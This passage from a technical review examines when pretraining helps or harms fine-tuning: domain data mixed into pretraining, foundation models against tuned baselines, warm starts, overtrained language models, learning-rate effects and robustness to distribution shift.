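Medical fine-tuning can make a model worse at medical language. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medically fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model with its general counterpart. The medical version scored lower on both tests of jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The paper attributes this to too much weight on a few components that respond to jargon, rather than to a reorganisation of the model's knowledge.

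Domain text may help more in languages that general models cover less well. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) continued the pretraining of a 7-billion-weight model on German medical text. The model then won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a general 24-billion-weight model, but it also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

These studies cover medicine only, and none of them repeats the PubMedBERT experiment by training a large model on domain text alone.

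### Mixing target data into pretraining

A laboratory that pretrains its own model can use its domain data in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) mixed domain text into pretraining and then fine-tuned on the same text. They work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. Their main model had a billion weights and trained on 200 billion tokens. Up to 5% of those tokens came from a domain dataset of 300 million tokens. At 5%, the dataset repeats about 33 times (200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million).

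They compared this with ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Both arms had tuned learning rates and stopped fine-tuning when the test loss stopped falling.

| Domain | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
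| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

These loss curves are flat enough that matching a 2% reduction in loss takes far more pretraining. Accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions rose by up to 6 points.

Baek and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting. Fine-tuning batches contain only domain text, and the test loss began to rise after about five passes through it. During pretraining, the domain examples are mixed with general text, so the model can train on them many more times before memorising them. The model also starts fine-tuning closer to the target, so it changes less and forgets less general knowledge. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning stage helped too, but not as much as including domain text in pretraining.

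The method fails when the domain dataset is too small for a long pretraining run. With 3 million tokens, even a 0.1% share of the pretraining mix means 67 repeats, and mixing the data in early could do worse than saving it for fine-tuning. With 30 million tokens, adding the data only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better than mixing it in throughout. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reviews earlier work that likewise found that the best number of repeats depends on the amount of target data, the computing budget and the model size.

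Which option is cheaper also depends on the domain. Baek and colleagues estimate that pretraining the small model with domain data becomes cheaper than fine-tuning a model three times its size after about a trillion tokens of use. This estimate applies where the small model performs about as well as the larger one, as it does on proofs, but not to chemistry, where most of the gap between them remained.

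### Predicting transfer before fine-tuning

Pretraining loss is an unreliable way to choose between pretrained language models. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better on target tasks than smaller models with the same pretraining loss. *UltraBERT* (2026) found that longer pretraining eventually stopped improving the fine-tuned scores of BERT-style models with 150 million and 1.3 billion weights, and that these scores did not directly follow the loss.

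Another approach is to measure how similar the source and target texts are. Gururangan and colleagues compared the 10,000 most common words in each domain, leaving out words such as "the". News and reviews shared many words with RoBERTa's general text, while biomedical and computer science papers shared far fewer. The lower overlap correctly suggested that the scientific domains would gain more from continued pretraining, but it couldn't predict the gains on individual tasks, which were 2.3 points on one biomedical task and 0.4 on the other.

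The Jensen–Shannon divergence also takes account of how often each word appears. If P and Q are the word frequencies in two bodies of text and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over all the words. The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the texts have no words in common. A word that makes up 4% of one text and never appears in the other adds 0.02.

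Baek and colleagues tested whether this and similar measures could predict the benefit of mixing target data into pretraining. In a controlled English-to-Japanese translation experiment, they varied the share of Japanese in the general text. As that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of early mixing rose from about 2% to 5%. Every measure tracked this change, with absolute correlations above 0.85.

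The measures did much worse at comparing different domains. They gave conflicting results on whether music, proofs or chemistry was closest to general web text, and none of the text-similarity measures ranked the three benefits correctly. Only the loss of an ordinary pretrained model after fine-tuning on each domain did, and this is weak evidence because a random ranking of three domains is right one time in six. Measuring this loss also requires fine-tuning a model, so it can help an engineer decide whether a new pretraining run is worthwhile, but it can't replace the fine-tuning.

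## When does pretraining fail to help, or do harm?

Pretraining can fail because the source data contain little that is useful for the target task, or because the pretrained weights respond badly to further training. The first cause is more likely in specialised fields such as genomics and forecasting, where small models trained only on the target data have matched or beaten much larger pretrained ones. Studies have found the second mainly in networks first trained to convergence on a small dataset, and in small language models pretrained for a very long time. Negative transfer, where pretraining makes results worse than training from scratch, is harder to establish because it requires training the same network both ways with suitable settings for each, and few of these studies did so.

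### Genomics, satellite images and forecasting

A foundation model is a large model pretrained once on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. After BERT's success with text, researchers built foundation models for DNA, satellite images and time series (measurements repeated over time). Many of the papers introducing these models compared them only with other pretrained models. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared them with models trained only on the target task's data, across more than fifty tasks.

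For DNA and satellite images, Xu and colleagues started from ordinary convolutional networks and automated the work an engineer would do to adapt them. One procedure searched for the width of the filters in each layer and the spacing between the positions each filter reads, and another then tuned the training settings. They limited the search so that the whole process never took much more compute than fine-tuning a foundation model.

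For forecasting, they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

x_t = c + a₁x_{t−1} + … + a_p x_{t−p}.

Standard software usually tries values of p only up to about five. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, which means fitting at most 513 numbers, and found that the long history was essential.

| Field | Measure | Best pretrained model | Tuned model from scratch | Standard model from scratch | Pretrained models that beat the tuned one |
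|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 18 tasks | Average score (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.761 | 0.694 | 0 of 10 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks | Average score (higher is better) | 78.8 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 3 of 11 |
| Forecasting, 28 tasks | Average error (lower is better) | 0.538 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 4 of 9 |

The most striking result is in genomics, where even a standard image-style network with no search or pretraining outscored six of the ten foundation models. Most of the tuned network's lead came from tasks about histone modifications, which are chemical changes to the proteins that DNA winds around.

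The forecasting result is weaker than the paper suggests. Xu and colleagues write at one point that autoregression forecasts better than every open foundation model, but four of the nine in their own table had lower average errors. All four were among the six models that were fine-tuned in the usual way, while the other three had little or no training on the target data. But the best model cut the error by only about 2%, and it used at least a million weights, compared with 513 for autoregression.

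Some details of the comparison probably favour training from scratch. Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' genomics scores from an earlier paper, so they tuned only their own models. They fine-tuned the satellite foundation models themselves, but their scores on older benchmarks were lower than the published ones. The search also gave each task its own network, while a foundation model's architecture is fixed. On satellite images, adjusting the filters gained 3.9 points over the standard network, and a pretrained network with equally suitable filters might have beaten both.

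The results are therefore a good guide to which available model to use, but they don't measure what pretraining adds to any one network. They also date from 2024. Newer foundation models may do better, but testing that also requires a tuned baseline.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a fifth of the target data, using the leading foundation models in each field. Two genomics models beat the tuned network, although none had done so with all the data. In the other two fields, only one model did. Scarce data strengthened the case for pretraining in genomics, as it does for photographs, but the pretrained models were still not clearly better in every field.

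The amount of pretraining data was a poor guide to a model's performance. A DNA model with 2.5 billion weights scored 0.656 after pretraining on 20.5 trillion letters from human genomes. A model of the same size from the same developers scored 0.697 after pretraining on 174 billion letters from many species, less than a hundredth as much data. Human genomes are nearly identical, so most of the larger dataset probably repeated what the model had already learned.

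### Predicting the next step in a business process

When an organisation handles a travel claim, its software logs each step, such as submission, approval and payment. Predicting the next step resembles predicting the next word, so researchers have tried fine-tuning language models for it. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) tests whether the language pretraining helps, using seven public logs of about 1,800 to 156,000 cases each.

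Researchers took GPT-2 models from 2019 and Qwen-3 models from 2025, with up to 4 billion weights, and replaced their word input and output layers with new ones for the steps in each log. They then fine-tuned the first and last blocks and the normalisation layers, keeping the other layers between those blocks frozen. In their trials, this worked at least as well as training every weight.

For two sizes of GPT-2, neither fine-tuning the pretrained model nor training a network with the same number and width of layers from random weights was consistently better. The smallest networks trained from scratch, with as few as 100,000 weights, generally scored higher than the much larger fine-tuned models in both accuracy and macro-F1, which counts rare steps as much as common ones.

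One baseline based on counting did nearly as well as the fine-tuned language models. It used only the current step and predicted whichever step had most often followed that one in the training data. On average, the fine-tuned models beat it on only two of the seven logs. The baseline took 1 or 2 seconds, while fine-tuning a Qwen-3 model took between 4 minutes and more than 4 hours.

Weytjens and Weber attribute the failure to the change of vocabulary. Once "approve request" becomes symbol number 7, what the language model learned about approvals no longer applies. That can't be the full explanation, because text pretraining helped a small language model classify photographs presented one pixel at a time, and pixels are no closer to words than process steps are. The logs may be too easy, since a model that can do well by remembering one step benefits little from the ability to relate distant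 symbols.

The comparison may also have put the pretrained models at a disadvantage. Weytjens and Weber chose a learning rate of 0.005 in pilot runs and used it for both the fine-tuned GPT-2 models and their from-scratch counterparts, but it may be too high for fine-tuning. That would also explain why freezing most of the network did no harm, because freezing protected those layers from large updates. The experiment also doesn't rule out a benefit from keeping the logs as text, which would let the model use what it learned about words in pretraining.

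### Medical images with larger networks and sources

The best-known failure of ImageNet pretraining comes from Raghu and colleagues, who found that it barely improved accuracy on large sets of retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Their networks had up to about 24 million weights. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) later tested Big Transfer networks ranging from that size to 380 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M.

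The study covered three tasks: naming skin conditions from 12,980 cases photographed with ordinary cameras, finding five conditions in about 167,000 chest X-rays, and predicting breast cancer from mammograms of about 60,000 cases. The baseline was a standard ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers searched for good settings for each network, then trained five or ten copies of the best version.

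| Network | Source | Skin conditions (accuracy) | Chest X-rays (AUC) | Mammograms (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 58.7 | 76.2 | 85.9 |
| Big Transfer, 24 million weights | ImageNet | 59.3 | 76.5 | 86.6 |
| Big Transfer, 24 million weights | ImageNet-21k | 61.9 | 76.8 | 86.8 |
| Big Transfer, 24 million weights | JFT-300M | 61.9 | 76.6 | 86.7 |
| Big Transfer, 380 million weights | ImageNet | 62.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 |
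| Big Transfer, 380 million weights | ImageNet-21k | 64.0 | 77.2 | 87.1 |
| Big Transfer, 380 million weights | JFT-300M | 64.0 | 77.4 | 87.1 |

Mustafa and colleagues conclude that transfer from ordinary photographs is very effective on medical images if the network and the pretraining dataset are large enough. Their evidence is convincing for skin conditions, where the largest network beat the baseline by 5.3 points. On mammograms, however, more than half of the 1.2-point gain came from changing the normalisation method while keeping the network and dataset sizes the same. Enlarging both then added only 0.5 points.

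Skin photographs look much more like the source images than X-rays do. Matsoukas and colleagues also found that pretraining improved on random weights more for skin photographs than for X-rays. Mustafa and colleagues showed that pretraining on a better source helps more than pretraining on ImageNet, by an amount that depends on the type of image. They didn't compare against a network trained from random weights, so their results can't overturn the earlier null result.

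A small gain in score can still save a lot of labelling. The largest network matched the baseline trained on all the data while using only 62% of the mammograms, 41% of the chest X-rays or 30% of the skin cases. It also needed fewer passes through the data. When Mustafa and colleagues cut the training data, every network's score fell by about the same proportion. The larger networks still scored higher, but their advantage did not grow. Mustafa and colleagues suggest that doing better with few examples will require pretraining on medical images.

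Scale may also have made the later layers more useful. In networks pretrained on the larger sources, these layers changed less during medical fine-tuning, and their outputs stayed closer to the originals. This is weak evidence of usefulness at best, because Raghu and colleagues saw a large network's early layers stay close even to random starting weights.

### When yesterday's weights are a bad start

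All these failures could have occurred because the source data contained too little that was useful for the target task. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) removed that possibility by taking the source and target data from the same collection. They trained a network on a random half of a dataset until it converged, then continued training it on the whole dataset. Engineers call this a warm start, and it's a natural way to update a model when new data arrive.

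The table compares an 18-layer ResNet trained this way with one trained on the whole dataset from random weights. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are common ways to compute weight updates.

| Dataset | SGD, from scratch | SGD, warm start | Adam, from scratch | Adam, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.4 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |

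Both approaches fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on unseen images. Even a few epochs of training on the first half of the data hurt its performance. The gap was larger when the first stage used less of the data, and it grew when new training images arrived in batches of 1,000. Logistic regression, whose loss has only one minimum, was almost unaffected.

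These networks are weak by modern standards. Ash and Adams used no data augmentation and a constant learning rate, and 78% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 96% that Inception v4 reached from scratch. They also tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates across the stages of training. Some warm-started networks then matched networks trained from scratch, but they took just as long to train. Their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, so they apparently had to forget what they had learned in the first stage.

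Regularisation didn't close the gap between warm-started networks and those trained from scratch either. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) tested a more extreme case, training on a tenth of the data for 1,000 epochs before adding the rest. It reports that ordinary dropout raised accuracy by 10.9 points after a warm start and by 10.1 points from scratch, so the gap barely changed.

### Shrinking the weights

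Ash and Adams attribute the problem to unbalanced gradients. A converged network is already confident about the old examples, so their loss and gradients are close to zero. The new examples produce much larger gradients and dominate the updates. Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight before training resumes:

θ ← λθ + p,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and p is a little random noise.

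Shrinking the weights reduces the network's confidence without changing its answers, at least in a plain network with no bias terms or normalisation. If such a network has L layers, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final scores by λ^L. With five layers and λ = 0.6, the scores shrink to 7.8% of their original values. If the network had scored the correct class 10 points above the only other class, the gap falls to 0.78 and the probability of the correct class falls from 99.995% to 69%. The loss on that example rises from almost nothing to 0.38, so old examples influence training again.

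When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, shrinking the weights to 0.6 of their size gave the same accuracy as training from scratch and took much less time. Some smaller factors gave slightly better accuracy and were still faster. Adding noise without shrinking the weights damaged what the network had learned and didn't fully close the accuracy gap with training from scratch.

Ash and Adams also ran an experiment closer to ordinary transfer, pretraining on one dataset and fine-tuning on different amounts of another. Pretraining often helped when target examples were few, but training from scratch frequently did better once there were enough of them. For some dissimilar pairs of datasets, training from scratch was better at every size. This is true negative transfer, because both methods used the same network and the same target examples. Ash and Adams couldn't predict how many examples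 it would take for training from scratch to do better, but shrinking the pretrained network's weights worked at least as well as the better of the two methods at every size.

It is less clear how often pretraining harms well-tuned networks. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in nearly all of Kornblith and colleagues' tuned comparisons, and detectors trained from scratch on COCO eventually matched pretrained ones. The closest parallel in language is ossification, in which very small pretrained models fine-tuned on Python did worse than models trained from scratch.

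### A training problem with a training remedy

Researchers now treat the warm-start gap as one form of loss of plasticity, where earlier training makes a network worse at learning from new data. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including units that stop responding to any input, optimisers designed for data that never change, and memorisation of early examples. *FIRE* (2026) groups the many remedies into partial resets such as shrink and perturb, penalties that keep the weights near their starting values, and methods that keep the network's features varied.

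The best answer to Ash and Adams comes from Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*. They argue that a warm-started network learns too timidly. Weights tend to grow during training, and the same update changes a large weight by a smaller proportion than a small one. For optimisers such as Adam, the effective learning rate is roughly

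η / ‖θ‖,

where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, each step has half as much effect. The usual practice of lowering η over time reduces it further, so the network keeps its old features and adjusts only the details.

Lyle and colleagues rescale each layer's weights to their original size during training and raise the learning rate again when new data arrive. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the whole dataset for another 70. With their method, final accuracy was the same whatever the size of the first subset. Removing either the rescaling or the well-timed learning-rate increase worsened the results.

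This is good evidence that the gap comes from how the network is trained and isn't an inevitable result of starting from old weights. It doesn't fully address Ash and Adams's earlier finding that some settings closed the gap but lost the time saved. Every network in the newer experiment trained for the same 70 epochs in the second stage, so the result is about accuracy and provides little evidence about speed.

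Raising the learning rate is also a risky remedy in ordinary fine-tuning. It helps a network discard features learned from a small early sample, but it could also discard useful features from a network pretrained on a huge dataset.

### Language models pretrained for too long

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* reports a problem in OLMo-1B, a public language model with about a billion weights, that small early samples can't explain. OLMo-1B's developers released copies saved at different points in pretraining. The paper fine-tunes each copy on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, using a learning rate tuned for that copy, and compares the results.

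Before fine-tuning, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on general question-answering tests such as ARC. The extra 700 billion tokens reduced its performance after fine-tuning to about that of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

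The harm depended on the task. When the same copies learned to answer questions about pictures, longer pretraining kept improving their scores on that task, while their scores on some general tests fell. An engineer who needs the model only for that task could ignore the drop. These comparisons show that more pretraining can be worse than less, but none included a model trained from scratch, so they don't show whether skipping pretraining would have been better.

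A 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such decline, but that may have been too few tokens. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion, or roughly 2,500 per weight. If the threshold grew in proportion to model size, a model with 7 billion weights would reach it at about 17 trillion. Nobody has shown that it grows this way, but 17 trillion is not far above the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama-3-8B.

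### Growing sensitivity to change

The paper's explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more easily damaged by any change to its weights. The test used small models of 15 to 90 million weights, pretrained on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. It added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text.

The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, extra pretraining improved the models more than it increased this damage, so it still helped after the noise was added. Beyond some point, the added damage outweighed the improvement, and that point came earlier with more noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, with higher learning rates having the same effect as more noise.

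Tuning the learning rate for each model removed some of the harm. With longer pretraining, the loss on the fine-tuning task itself eventually rose for two of six tasks (sentence inference and sorting questions by type), and the loss on web text rose for four. Lower learning rates protect what the model already knows but can prevent it from learning the new task well.

A simplified two-layer network shows how growing sensitivity can arise. It learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose the nth feature has strength σₙ, the network has d inputs, and someone later adds noise of variance γ² to every weight. Learning that feature then changes the final pretraining loss by about

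(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ.

Learning a feature of strength σₙ lowers the loss by σₙ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise in the weights, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σₙ, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and γ = 0.05, the two effects cancel at a strength of 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the final loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Pretraining long enough to learn the weak features therefore does harm if the weights are later disturbed.

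The paper proves a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task uses the same features at sufficiently different strengths. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights delays the harm but makes the network worse at the new task. These theorems concern loss on the pretraining task, so they explain forgetting better than OLMo-1B's lower score on following instructions.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some separate evidence that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. It took copies of BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and disturbed them slightly during fine-tuning. With longer pretraining, a small disturbance could lead to a solution separated from the undisturbed one by a higher barrier in the loss. The same happened with OLMo on mathematics problems, but longer pretraining had the opposite effect in small image networks. These experiments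 measured stability, and a different solution isn't necessarily worse.

### Too many tokens, or too low a learning rate?

Developers normally lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so a later checkpoint has trained both for longer and at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that these lower rates cause much of the harm from overly long pretraining.

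The argument concerns sharpness, the opposite of the flatness described earlier. If the loss curves too steeply for the learning rate, η, gradient descent overshoots and leaves the region. In simple settings, sharpness therefore rises to about 2/η and stays there. Halving the learning rate during pretraining doubles this limit, so the network can settle in a sharper region. Fine-tuning at an ordinary learning rate then displaces the weights more.

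Two of the models Rofin and colleagues studied, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. The models' estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant stage and rose quickly once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in pretraining, although the model had been training on new tokens all along. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation.

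The number of pretraining tokens still seems to matter. The small models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* all finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive, so the final learning rate can't be the only cause. But a longer schedule also includes more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of the token count from that of the learning rate.

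Experiments that deliberately vary the learning-rate schedule provide stronger evidence. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion weights with a constant learning rate and with six schedules that lowered it. They then searched a wide range of fine-tuning learning rates for every model.

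| Model size | Constant rate, before fine-tuning | Constant rate, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 1.7 points behind | 0.3 points ahead |
| 8 billion weights | 0.8 points behind | 1.1 points ahead |

Each figure compares the constant rate with the best of the other six schedules on that measure. The models with a constant rate also lay in flatter regions, as expected from the sharpness argument. A lead of 0.3 points is too small to rely on, but Yano and colleagues found leads of 0.8 and 1.1 points when they added another stage of training on selected high-quality data before fine-tuning. Choosing the model with the best pretraining scores, as is usual, would have meant rejecting the better starting point every time.

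### What an engineer can change

Someone who downloads a pretrained model can't change its pretraining schedule, but can fine-tune it more gently. In tests on four models with about a billion weights, Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates during fine-tuning preserved more general ability, even when every run reached the same training loss. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change in the model's internal features but less than doubles the improvement in the loss, so reaching the same loss with large steps disturbs more of what the model had learned.

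They recommend the lowest rate that doesn't reduce performance on the new task. Finding it still requires validation data from that task, because their comparisons used training loss and didn't measure performance on new instructions.

Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning also helps. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same OLMo-1B copies to compare ordinary fine-tuning with two alternatives. One includes a fixed share of pretraining examples throughout, and the other moves gradually from the pretraining task to the new one. Both kept strong scores on the instruction task, and long pretraining harmed them less than it harmed ordinary fine-tuning, which switches tasks abruptly. All three methods started from the same pretrained weights, so at least part of the damage came from how the model was fine-tuned.

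## Does a fine-tuned model hold up better on unfamiliar data?

A fine-tuned model usually does better on unfamiliar data than one trained from scratch, especially when the new data contain something the target training data lacked, such as sketches instead of photographs. Pretraining helps much less when the training data are biased, as when nearly every photograph of a cat shows it indoors. Ordinary fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, but training the output layer first or averaging the weights of several models recovers much of the loss.

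### Why equal test scores can hide a difference

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet at two learning rates. The two models differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted test sets, which include sketches and paintings of the same kinds of objects.

Training data determine how a model behaves only on inputs like themselves. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove this for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of the inputs. If gradient descent starts from weights w_init, it ends at

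ŵ = w_ref + P w_init.

Here w_ref depends only on the training data, and P keeps the part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to every training input. Suppose one input measures how dark a photograph is, and it is zero in every training example because all of them were taken in daylight. That input never affects the loss, so training doesn't change its weight. A bad weight wouldn't affect results on a daytime test set, but it would affect predictions for photographs taken at night. The weight stays random if it was initialised randomly, but pretraining may have given it a useful value.

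Models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on shifted data, so researchers often compare models by their effective robustness:

ρ = A_shift − β(A_ref).

A_ref and A_shift are the model's accuracies on familiar and shifted data. β(A_ref) is the expected accuracy on shifted data of a model that was trained only on the target data and has the same accuracy on familiar data. If from-scratch models that score 80% on photographs typically score 60% on sketches, a fine-tuned model that scores 80% on photographs and 68% on sketches has an effective robustness of 8 percentage points.

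### What improved when plain accuracy didn't

Kaiming He and colleagues found that long training from scratch could match ImageNet pretraining on COCO. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pretraining has benefits that plain accuracy doesn't measure. They pretrained networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

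One test used adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. An ordinary network classified 96.0% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly but none of the attacked ones. The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. The first two rows of the table compare networks trained this way.

| Measure (%) | CIFAR-10, scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
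|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images | 87.3 | 87.1 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 45.8 | 57.4 | 24.3 | 33.5 |
| Error after training on wrong labels | 28.7 | 15.9 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| Error after training on unbalanced classes | 23.7 | 8.0 | 69.7 | 37.8 |
| Calibration error | 6.4 | 2.9 | 13.3 | 3.6 |

The wrong-label row summarises 11 levels of corruption, from no labels randomised to all of them. In the unbalanced datasets, the largest class had 20 times as many images as the smallest. Calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

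Pretraining improved resistance to adversarial attacks even though accuracy on normal images barely changed, but this gain required attacked images during pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Pretraining on normal images gave little protection, so an engineer who downloads a standard ImageNet model shouldn't expect this benefit.

The causes of the other gains are less clear. In the wrong-label test, the pretrained networks trained for 10 epochs and the networks without pretraining for 100. Longer training gives a network more time to memorise wrong labels, so part of the gain may come from the shorter schedule, although pretraining makes such a short schedule practical. The unbalanced datasets were also smaller than the full ones, so some of that gain is probably the usual benefit of pretraining when data are scarce.

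### New conditions and biased data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data beyond that expected of a model trained from scratch with the same ImageNet accuracy. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none exceeded 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, a second test set built to resemble the original. The largest model had a billion weights and had learned from 2 billion captioned images, so more pretraining seems unlikely to help much on ImageNet-V2.

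They then created four artificial shifts. Two introduced something new, by tinting the test images or turning them upside down. The other two only rearranged what was already in the training data. In one, a tint no longer appeared with the particular classes it had accompanied in training, and in the other, some classes became more or less common. Pretrained models had clear effective robustness on the first two shifts and almost none on the last two. This agrees with the theorem, since the starting weights matter only where the training data don't determine what the model learns.

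In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can learn to judge hair colour partly by gender. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness over training from scratch.

Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 pictures worked much better. Half were ordinary photographs and half were copies with the hair colour changed, so the two classes differed only in hair colour. The model also worked well on pictures of men, although all 64 training pictures showed women. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs were robust too, but needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy. Pretraining therefore made a small, unbiased dataset sufficient, though it didn't remove the bias itself.

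More recent work also finds that pretraining gives only limited protection against bias. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that ImageNet pretraining improved an ordinary classifier on CelebA, but the classifier's effective robustness was still well below that of a generative classifier (one that learns what images of each class look like) trained from scratch. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that pretraining raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on controlled shifts and from 53.9% to 61.6% on real-world data. Shifts involving misleading links between a feature and a label remained the hardest.

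Such gains come partly from greater robustness and partly from better accuracy in general. *nnFoundation* (2026), which pretrains models for radiology scans, reports enough to estimate each part. It measures accuracy with the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well the region a model marks overlaps the true one. Models trained from scratch scored 70.4 on shifted scans, which was 87.4% of their score on familiar scans. Pretraining raised the score on shifted scans by 4.5 points and that percentage by 1.4 points. These figures imply scores on familiar scans of about 80.5 without pretraining and 84.3 with it, so roughly three quarters of the gain on shifted scans came from better accuracy in general.

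In robotics, *HEX* (2026) reports that pretraining mainly sped up training on a familiar task, but also improved results with unseen objects and new target positions.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning normally beats frozen features on familiar data, but Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found that frozen features did better on eight of ten test sets that differed from the training data (*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, 2022). They also tried training only the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

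| Training data and test data | Fine-tuned | Frozen features | Output layer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on a close imitation | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on another photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Animals, tested on other types of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
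| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average on familiar data (six datasets) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Without the sketches, frozen features' average lead over fine-tuning falls from 6.9 points to 5.0. Kumar and colleagues also report that both methods did better than training from scratch, so distortion reduces the benefit of pretraining but doesn't eliminate it.

They explain the problem using a two-layer linear network, which predicts v · (Bx). The matrix B turns the input x into features, and v holds the weights of the output layer. With squared error, one training step on an example with answer y changes B by

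ΔB = 2η(y − v · Bx)vxᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. Every change to B is a multiple of a training input, so B stays the same in directions that no training example uses. But v applies to all inputs. Fine-tuning adjusts v to suit the changed features, and it then fits the unchanged ones badly.

Suppose the correct output is y = x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, is already right, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The output weight v starts at 0 and should become 1. Every training example has x₂ = 0.

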